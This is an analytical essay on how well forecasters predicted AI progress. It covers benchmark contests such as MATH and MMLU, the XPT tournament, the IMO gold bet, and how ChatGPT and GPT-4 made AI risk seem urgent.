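| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
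|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | no |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | no |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes |

The MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to reach 52% in 2025, but it almost reached that level in the first year.

The last column matters more than the gap in points. Suppose two people forecast 57.1% on MMLU using bell curves, one with a 90% range of 7 points either way and the other with a range of 27 points either way. Both missed by 10.4 points, but the cautious forecaster had put about four times as much probability near the actual score. If the score had been exactly 57.1%, the confident forecaster would have had about four times as much there. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a narrow range therefore scores better than a wide one when the forecast is accurate and worse when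 it is far off. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and language models are penalised in the same way.

A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges contain the actual result about 90% of the time. On four independent questions, such a forecaster would miss two or more times only about 5% of the time. The contest's forecasters missed twice, on MATH and MMLU. This is somewhat weaker evidence of poor calibration than the 5% figure suggests, because better language models raise scores on both benchmarks, so the two misses were partly the same mistake.

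Timing also contributed to the error. Google published the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. The record until then was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The result came from Minerva, a version of Google's language model PaLM trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, tried each problem many times and gave its most common answer. Timing doesn't explain the next year's error, though. The original forecast for June 2023 was 21%, and the result was 69.6%.

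Forecasters could have found precedents for a jump as large as the one on MATH. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. With so few attempts at MATH on record in 2021, a much wider forecast range would have been sensible.

The forecasts may have been poor because the forecasters weren't trying very hard, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought that even without the limit the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety had no limit on its distribution and was forecasting for 2026, yet the June 2022 score was already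 at about the 75th percentile of its forecast.

Steinhardt suspected that machine learning researchers would have done even worse. He had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and at least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond any model's ability. He based his suspicion mostly on conversations, because nobody had recorded researchers' forecasts for these scores, although a 2016 survey had collected their predicted dates for other near-term milestones.

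He also worried that abilities were improving quickly while robustness, which matters for safety, was improving slowly. The contest is weak evidence for such a broad claim because it included only one robustness benchmark, and the score on it was less than four points below the forecast.

### The second round

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his probabilities for MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023, with his reasons. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the results. The MATH score of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU score of 86.4% was at the 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than him.

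Both results fell near the middle of his ranges, as one would expect of a good forecaster. But two questions are too few to establish calibration, because the same would have happened to someone whose ranges were much too wide.

Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated progress on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that just combining the strengths of Minerva and Chinchilla would give 74.2%. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored far above the forecasters' range.

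Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics had raised the MATH record by about 19 points. He guessed that about 11 points came from GPT-4 being larger than Minerva and training on more text, and about 8 from training on correct step-by-step solutions. He also guessed that it lost about a point because it had seen less mathematical text than Minerva. He had listed most of these sources in advance, but he forgot that a larger model would also get more training data. On MMLU, most of the improvement came from scaling up, as he had expected.

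This round changed his opinion of experts. He ranked the AI experts in another tournament, the XPT, above its superforecasters, and ranked both groups above Hypermind's forecasters. He thought experts might do much better when they had to write down numbers, with a little money at stake, than in casual conversation. Experts who volunteer for a forecasting tournament may also be unusually good at it.

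At least one participant knew GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did, and he did not forecast on that question. A forecast of the best published score is therefore partly a forecast of when companies will publish. The result also depends on which methods the rules allow. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run programs reached 84.3% on MATH. A commenter familiar with the dataset argued that this shouldn't count, because the contests don't allow calculators and a short program can solve many of the problems by trying every possible answer.

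### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast and debated threats to humanity in four stages from June to October 2022. The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY, the third benchmark in the table, is a reading test with long passages.

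| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters clearly did worse than the experts on AI. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that greatly overstates the evidence because the questions were not independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved.

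Some of the gap may have come from what each group had read. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only about five points above what Minerva had just achieved. The experts' was much higher, perhaps only because they knew about Minerva. Superforecasters raised their numbers in the later stages, and one participant cited the first results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Scoring the contest's forecasts therefore changed later forecasts, though not by enough.

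Across all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts expected faster change, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to expect too much of their own fields, but AI advanced even faster than its specialists expected.

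Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

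The specialists had given much higher probabilities of human extinction from AI than the superforecasters had, and months of debate had barely changed either group's views. The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk to trust, but when the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with the risks they expected by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero.

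This result partly reflects the limits of the test, since the accuracy scores covered hydrogen prices and bioweapons as well as AI, and someone can be right about MATH while misjudging whether people would keep control of a much more capable system. Still, it weakens two popular arguments, that good forecasters aren't worried about AI and that the people who predicted its recent progress are worried. The next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

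### A gold medal by 2025

The superforecasters gave their lowest probability in the table to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six problems worth seven points each, and about 8% win gold.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in November 2021 about whether AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. They were arguing about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky thought it had with AlphaGo. This was the only near-term event they could settle on for which they gave different odds. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance. Christiano at first gave it less than 4%, but raised this to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, as he explains in *Will an AI get gold on any International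 Math Olympiad*.

He went higher because machines can solve many geometry problems and inequalities by calculations that no student would have time for, and because four solved problems are enough for gold in some years. An AI would also have four contests to try, from 2022 to 2025, and one of them might be easy. He gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also wrote that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. By Bayes' rule, the first change implies that he thought an early gold was about twice as likely if transformative AI comes by 2040 as if it doesn't. Few forecasters say in advance how a result would change their views, though doing so prevents them from deciding afterwards that the result never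 mattered.

In 2024 two DeepMind systems solved four problems and scored 28 of 42 points, enough for silver. But experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a year later a version of Google's Gemini read the problems in ordinary language and solved five of them within the time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators gave its answers 35 points. OpenAI also announced a gold-level result, achieved without tools or internet access, in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

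The table scores the forecasts with the logarithmic rule, using base 2 so that the penalty is in bits. Each extra bit means the forecaster gave the event half as much probability. The exact conditions differed slightly between forecasts.

| Forecaster | Date | Chance of gold | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | 16% | 2.6 |
| Christiano | 2021 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Metaculus crowd | 2021 | about 8% | 3.6 |
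| XPT domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 |

Yudkowsky therefore won by one bit, the credit Christiano had promised him. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because the probabilities they gave that outcome, 92% and 84%, were so close. A single bet at such odds shows little about who is the better forecaster. The event was unlikely according to all five forecasts, and even some people close to the work agreed. Alex Wei, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the result, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that a colleague asked him in his first week when a model would win gold, and that he thought 2025 "really unlikely".

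In late 2021, the median Metaculus forecast for AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad was 2039. After the Minerva result in mid-2022, forecasters on a similar question cut their expected wait from ten years to seven. AI reached the gold-medal standard in mid-2025.

The gold showed very little new ability, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates Olympiad problems for difficulty on a scale from 5 to about 50. Both companies' systems solved the five problems rated 5 to 25, but neither solved the sixth, rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below. In May, Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest, and one of DeepMind's systems had solved a 40 in 2024. The new achievement was mostly reliability, because the models wrote five complete proofs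 without a logical gap and had only one chance to submit.

That is a good argument against seeing the medal as a leap, and it also slightly supports Christiano. AI won gold in an unusually easy year, much as he had imagined, and failed on the hardest problem. The progression from silver in 2024 to the American problem in May and gold in July also looks more like steady progress than a jump. But Christiano had described how this could happen and still gave it only an 8% chance, so he was probably too confident, and the superforecasters were much more so.

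### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters have overestimated some kinds of AI progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI from Metaculus, and by June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Taken together, the 69 results were spread evenly across the percentiles of the crowd's forecasts, as one would expect if the crowd were unbiased and well calibrated.

The even spread came from errors in opposite directions. The crowd's forecasts tended to be too low for benchmarks, where results fell at high percentiles, and too high for computing hardware and the number of research papers, where results fell at low percentiles. Forecasts of economic indicators were also slightly too high, though that could be chance.

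This looks like the pattern in radiology, where test scores rose quickly and everything else lagged behind, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Some hardware questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and some of which have no graphics chips. Others were about graphics chip prices, which rose during the pandemic because of shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they can't show whether the pattern lasted.

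The crowd's forecasts weren't very informative either. On average, they scored 0.70 bits better than an even spread of probability over the plausible range, so they typically gave the actual result about 1.6 times as much probability. Across all of Metaculus's numerical questions, the average was 2.17 bits, or about 4.5 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI forecasts, because those questions often closed more than a year before the answer was known.

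### The forecasts for 2025

A later group of 421 people came much closer with their forecasts for the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected the forecasts, and Epoch AI analysed the results. The starting scores include those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
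| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts predicted big changes in a single year, and two of the five were almost exactly right. But four of the five results were above the median forecast, so forecasters may still have had a slight tendency to underestimate progress. The largest miss was on Cybench, where many forecasters had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking.

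SWE-bench Verified is the exception, though the forecasters may have been less wrong than they seem. Epoch AI analysed the results and doubted that faulty questions had held the scores down. But in February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those audited (about 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%, below the forecast of 88%.

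Most of the 421 forecasters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Those who gave such early dates scored about the same as those who gave later ones, though they might have been expected to do best when AI moves fast. The XPT also found little relation between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs. A forecaster can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still put AGI decades away if they believe that benchmarks leave out most of what a job requires.

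The forecasters' biggest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion and was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was around $6.4 billion. Even from the true figure, the tripling that many of the more optimistic forecasters expected would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

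They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which Epoch AI judged to have happened. Giving a 30% chance to one event that then happened is not a serious error, but their reasons were partly wrong, because many hadn't expected models to offer meaningful help to people with only basic training.

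In the earlier Metaculus tournament, the crowd underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise and perhaps overestimated how fast economic effects would appear. In 2025, forecasters were close on benchmarks but greatly underestimated revenue. Anyone who had responded to the earlier errors by expecting slower commercial growth would have made a worse revenue forecast in 2025.

Doing well one year didn't guarantee doing well the next, either. Cotra came third of the 421. She published new forecasts in mid-January 2026, and by early March the one for METR's time horizon on software tasks already looked too low, as she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

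### What replaced MATH and MMLU

By 2026 the leading models all scored near the top on MATH and MMLU, so researchers could no longer learn much from either test about which model was better. OpenAI's Olympiad announcement describes how quickly mathematics tests have had to get harder, using the time a typical problem takes the best human solvers: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K (school word problems), 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for the AIME (an American contest) and 100 minutes for the Olympiad.

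The mathematics forecasts for 2025 used FrontierMath instead. According to Epoch AI, the best score before o3 was only 2%. The best score reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, which still left much room for improvement.

Some forecasters now also predict what AI will do in real research. Cotra, for example, predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer, AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems and she decided that she had been wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. Forecasts about MATH were easier to score because the benchmark has an answer key, so everyone could agree on the result the day Google published it.

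## ChatGPT and GPT-4: how the risk came to be treated as urgent

By 2022 AI had repeatedly surprised the people who forecast benchmark scores, but few others followed those scores. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, two of the best-known AI researchers had begun to expect human-level AI much sooner, the heads of the leading companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and 28 countries had attended a summit on AI safety. A few researchers and one large funder had begun to treat the risk as urgent years earlier, when there was less evidence for it.

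### The earlier steps

The panel that met at Asilomar in 2009 saw no need for immediate action, but in January 2015 both its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, signed an open letter calling for more research on keeping AI safe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had just held a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the letter and said that rapid progress in AI had made such research timely. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), lists recent successes in speech recognition, image classification and translation. It adds that once a method makes money, even small improvements are worth large sums, which attracts more investment.

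Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Legg all signed the letter, which is good evidence that concern about safety had become respectable. But the letter contains no date or probability, so it is almost no evidence about timelines. Someone who expected AGI in 2025 or in 2125 could agree with it. Musk promised $10 million for research grants a few days later, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

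Writing for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) estimated in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that there was at least a 10% chance of TAI by 2036. His definition included AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a world-changing technology, and AI that could do most of the full-time jobs of 2016 at a similar cost. He was only moderately confident in the 10%, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would yield an estimate of at least 1%.

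Karnofsky relied little on surveys or trends in computer power. He had asked three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, which kinds of reasoning AI still could not do. They made a list with three colleagues and discussed how each problem might be solved. The list was not obviously long, several problems might have the same solution, and none clearly required a decade of trial and error. Karnofsky thought that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three more advances of similar importance, might be enough for TAI.

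Karnofsky more or less admitted that this was weak evidence. The three advisers were his friends, and he could not publish most of the conversations. But he explained what would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of problems, and he compared it with other forecasts. For example, he gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. Muehlhauser, whose review he used, was more cautious, writing that people knew "very little" about when such AI would arrive. His own 70% range was 10 to 120 years, though he confidently and correctly predicted that within ten years no machine would be able to do nearly all human occupations. Karnofsky's forecast has ten years left, and we would expect no TAI so far whether the true chance was 10% or 1%.

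In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that a 10% chance of TAI by 2036 was enough to act on because the stakes more than made up for the low probability. He also considered 20 years a short time for a philanthropist, because it can take decades to build up a research field. Without a real chance of TAI by 2036, Open Philanthropy would still have funded the work, but with lower priority. Karnofsky had once thought differently, and wrote in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that his view of AI risk had changed "fairly dramatically" over several years.

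In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than groups working only on reducing risk.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, shortened its timeline at about the same time. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives four reasons: AI research was attracting more money and talent, leading companies had made AGI their stated goal, their work was starting to look profitable, and AlphaGo had won. MIRI's staff saw no large new idea in AlphaGo, so they concluded that known methods faced fewer obstacles than they had thought, and that other fields might also need fewer breakthroughs.

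MIRI is the clearest example of a group that cited AlphaGo as a reason for an earlier timeline. The size of the change can't be measured, because MIRI said only that its researchers now gave AGI before 2035 a "moderately higher probability" than a year or two before. In response, MIRI put more effort into its relationships with OpenAI and DeepMind, because new companies would have less time to catch up, and kept some new research private to avoid helping anyone build AGI sooner.

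### ChatGPT's uptake and GPT-4's exams

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Its underlying model had finished training early that year, and developers could already pay to use similar models. OpenAI had trained the model further on example conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, so it answered questions instead of continuing the text.

ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release. The bank UBS estimated from web traffic that it had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after release. UBS could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster. OpenAI later reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. Revenue also grew much faster than forecasters had expected.

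OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and published the model's results on exams written for people, along with the percentage of human candidates it had outscored.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (for American lawyers) | about 10th | about 90th |
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 40th | 88th |
| SAT mathematics | 70th | 89th |
| GRE verbal (graduate school entrance) | 63rd | 99th |
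| AP English Literature (high school) | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | below 5th | below 5th |

The most famous result, GPT-4's 90th percentile on the bar exam, was misleading. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, found that the percentile seemed to come from a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed in July. He estimated that GPT-4 would be at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers, and the 42nd on the essays. Among those who passed, it would be at about the 48th percentile, and the 15th on the essays. He also questioned how the essays had been marked. But GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 was a comfortable pass and GPT-3.5's 213 was a clear fail, so the improvement was large even if the percentile was wrong.

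Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised two other problems. The first was that GPT-4 might have seen some of the questions in training. The programmer Horace He had tested it on easy Codeforces problems, and it solved all ten from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. OpenAI had looked for exam questions in the training data and found that removing them made little difference to most scores. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that OpenAI had searched for exact matches and could have missed reworded questions. Their second objection was that exams were the wrong test, because a language model that passes the bar exam may lack the many untested skills that a lawyer who passes usually has.

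### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton had long expected human-level AI to be far off. In 2015 he told the *New Yorker* that it would come "no sooner than 2070". In March 2023 he told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 or less. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google to speak freely, and quoted him recalling his earlier estimate as "30 to 50 years or even longer". Two days later he wrote on Twitter, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence."

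Within two months, he gave accounts of his old forecast that differed by a decade, but the 2015 interview confirms that he had expected advanced AI to be far off. Counted from 2023, the old forecast of 30 to 50 years means 2053 to 2073, and the new one of 5 to 20 years means 2028 to 2043, so the two ranges don't overlap.

Hinton's main argument was that machines might learn better than people do. He told *MIT Technology Review* that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any person. He concluded that its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. Digital models can also share what they learn faster than people, who have to teach one another through language. If 10,000 copies of a model each study something different, developers can combine the changes to their parameters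 so that every copy knows all of it.

The argument about sharing is good and doesn't depend on any test score. The comparison of knowledge is weaker, because language models train on far more text than anyone could read. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 24,000 years to finish Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. A model trained on that much text might contain more knowledge than a person even if its learning algorithm is much worse.

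Bengio changed his mind more gradually. Like most researchers, he first used ChatGPT to look for its mistakes, and only later began to worry about how few there were. When he signed a letter in favour of a pause in March 2023, he said he probably wouldn't have signed it a year earlier, but an unexpected acceleration had changed his opinion. The systems could now converse well enough for people to mistake them for humans. In August he wrote on his website that he had moved his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence".

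Hinton and Bengio both estimated 5 to 20 years, but this is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. They have known each other for decades, and Hinton published his range three months before Bengio. Neither built a model like Cotra's that would let others check the numbers. Hinton's earlier forecast about radiologists had also been too early, so his judgement about dates does not deserve special trust. In August 2025 he again said that AGI was probably five to 20 years away. Taken literally, this moves both ends of his 2023 range two years later. Both men's 2023 ranges start in 2028, so nobody can score them yet.

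### The letters and the first government responses

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published a letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Bengio, Musk and Marcus. No laboratory is known to have paused because of it. Altman, the head of OpenAI, criticised the letter but said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. Musk's company later trained Grok 4 with roughly 25 times as much compute as outsiders estimate was used for GPT-4.

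On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed it. The statement included no call for a particular action, which made it easy to sign, and it contained no date. It was still much stronger than the 2015 letter, which did not mention extinction.

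Governments reacted within weeks, though at first to other problems. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March over privacy and lifted the block a month later. In July, seven American companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their systems before release. In October, President Biden ordered companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with the results of its safety tests. In November, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. Britain also set up an institute to test new models. The European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December, puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

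President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, a month before the release of Grok-3, the first model thought to exceed the order's threshold. The Future of Life Institute has continued to collect signatures, and counts about 134,000 for its 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

### Did urgency follow measurement?

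Epoch AI's Capabilities Index suggests that alarm about AI did not closely follow measured progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began to rise nearly twice as fast around April 2024. Hinton, Bengio and the signatories of the 2023 letters had become alarmed about a year earlier. When progress sped up, governments did not become correspondingly more worried. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

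But people can reasonably react to how capable AI is as well as how fast it is improving. A system that passes the bar exam is news even if progress has been steady, especially to someone who had thought it was decades away. Epoch AI could also detect the acceleration only in hindsight, because it needed data from well after April 2024. So the timing of the 2023 alarm doesn't show that it was irrational.

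Many people think that using ChatGPT persuaded researchers and officials more than any score did. The order of events supports this. In the first half of 2022, Chinchilla, PaLM and Minerva set records on many benchmarks, and the Metaculus crowd moved its forecast date for advanced AI years earlier, but politicians and newspapers paid little attention. ChatGPT was new in that anyone could try it, though it was not a comparable advance in test scores. Even MIRI, where people were already worried, reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its team more than they had expected.

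The explanation works less well for the general public. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022 and 52% in the summer of 2023. By then only 18% had used ChatGPT, so most people had formed their opinion in some other way, probably from the news.

The events of 2023 also test Yudkowsky's prediction that no AI result would work as a fire alarm. MIRI, his own organisation, later wrote that ChatGPT and other developments seemed to have made extinction risk much easier to discuss, including with policymakers. In his account, that is much of what a fire alarm does. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the group then made public communication and policy its top priority because it had become less hopeful about solving the technical problem in time and more hopeful about an international agreement to stop. Yudkowsky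 was more accurate about what experts would learn. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his prediction that after the next breakthrough "we still won't know how many more breakthroughs are needed". After GPT-4, well-informed people still disagreed by decades about when advanced AI would arrive.

### The critics

LeCun had signed the 2015 letter with Hinton and Bengio, but he refused to sign either of the 2023 documents. He argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI because they lack a model of the physical world and cannot plan. He expected engineers to make later systems safe while developing them, as they had with jet engines.

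In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but GPT-4 could answer such questions a year later. His broader claim about what models can learn from text is harder to judge, because companies now add images, long reasoning and a great deal of trial-and-error training. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that is trying a different approach, and he has not changed his mind about language models. His dates were always closer to the others' than the argument suggested. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", which is within Hinton's range. He and Hinton mainly disagree about which methods will work and whether people will stay in control.

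Marcus agreed that the risk was urgent but did not accept the early dates forecast for AGI. He told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI was already dangerous because it was unreliable and companies were releasing it widely. As of 2026, he still argues that language models alone won't lead to AGI. He has a bet with Brundage on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten difficult tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, by the end of 2027.

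Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the pause letter distracted people from existing harms. In 2025 they developed this objection into the view that AI is a "normal technology" and, like electricity, will take decades to transform the economy because organisations change slowly. ChatGPT's growth seems to contradict this view, but they argue that counting users exaggerates its effect. They cite a 2024 survey that found about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

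That is a fair point about the economy as a whole, and it fits the slow spread of robotaxis, but it is much less reassuring about risk. AI can speed up AI research even if no other industry adopts it. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's own research concerns a single company, whose staff already use the newest models.

### Did Open Philanthropy's timelines misdirect its money?

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had been far too relaxed about AI before ChatGPT. He claimed that it had favoured a median date for advanced AI at least 30 years away, as in Cotra's 2020 report, and a low chance of disaster, and that these views determined its funding. He asked whether anyone could show that people who expected advanced AI sooner had real power over large sums. He rejected the forecast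 of a 10% chance by 2036 as a defence, comparing it to an expert telling passengers on a ship that has hit an iceberg that there is a 10% chance of it sinking within a week.

Several people involved disagreed about what had been believed about when AGI would arrive. In 2017, Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked some of its staff to draw their probability curves for AGI. He reported eight median dates: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, 16 years earlier than Cotra's median. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than her report forecast. He linked the mood of 2017 to AlphaGo and to some safety researchers who had argued that AGI was only five years away.

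A reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the forum LessWrong claims that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios in which advanced AI arrives sooner and the risk is higher, partly because staff thought they could do more good there. The reasons Open Philanthropy published for its OpenAI grant support this, and they are better evidence than anyone's memory because they date from 2017 and mention transformative AI within 20 years. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy employee also denied that the organisation had a single view.

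Yudkowsky has a better case about what Open Philanthropy promoted in public. Its best-known forecast was Cotra's, and in 2021 Karnofsky published an even later median of about 2060. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion remembered a private event in 2018 where people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy took early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that others would hear that AI was important but not that it was risky. By this account, outsiders saw later dates than some insiders believed.

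Nobody can yet say that the later dates were wrong because, as a commenter called titotal pointed out, neither AGI nor a disaster has happened. Matthew Barnett, who has also written about AI timelines, added that Cotra's definition of TAI was very demanding and that his own median for it was still about 2045. But Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress has already proved wrong, and in 2022 she moved her own median ten years earlier.

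Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would end the world by 2030. But in December 2022, just after ChatGPT was released, he guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here" and that a child conceived then had a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. He says he never meant to offer a timeline and that Cotra would have done better to say "I don't know".

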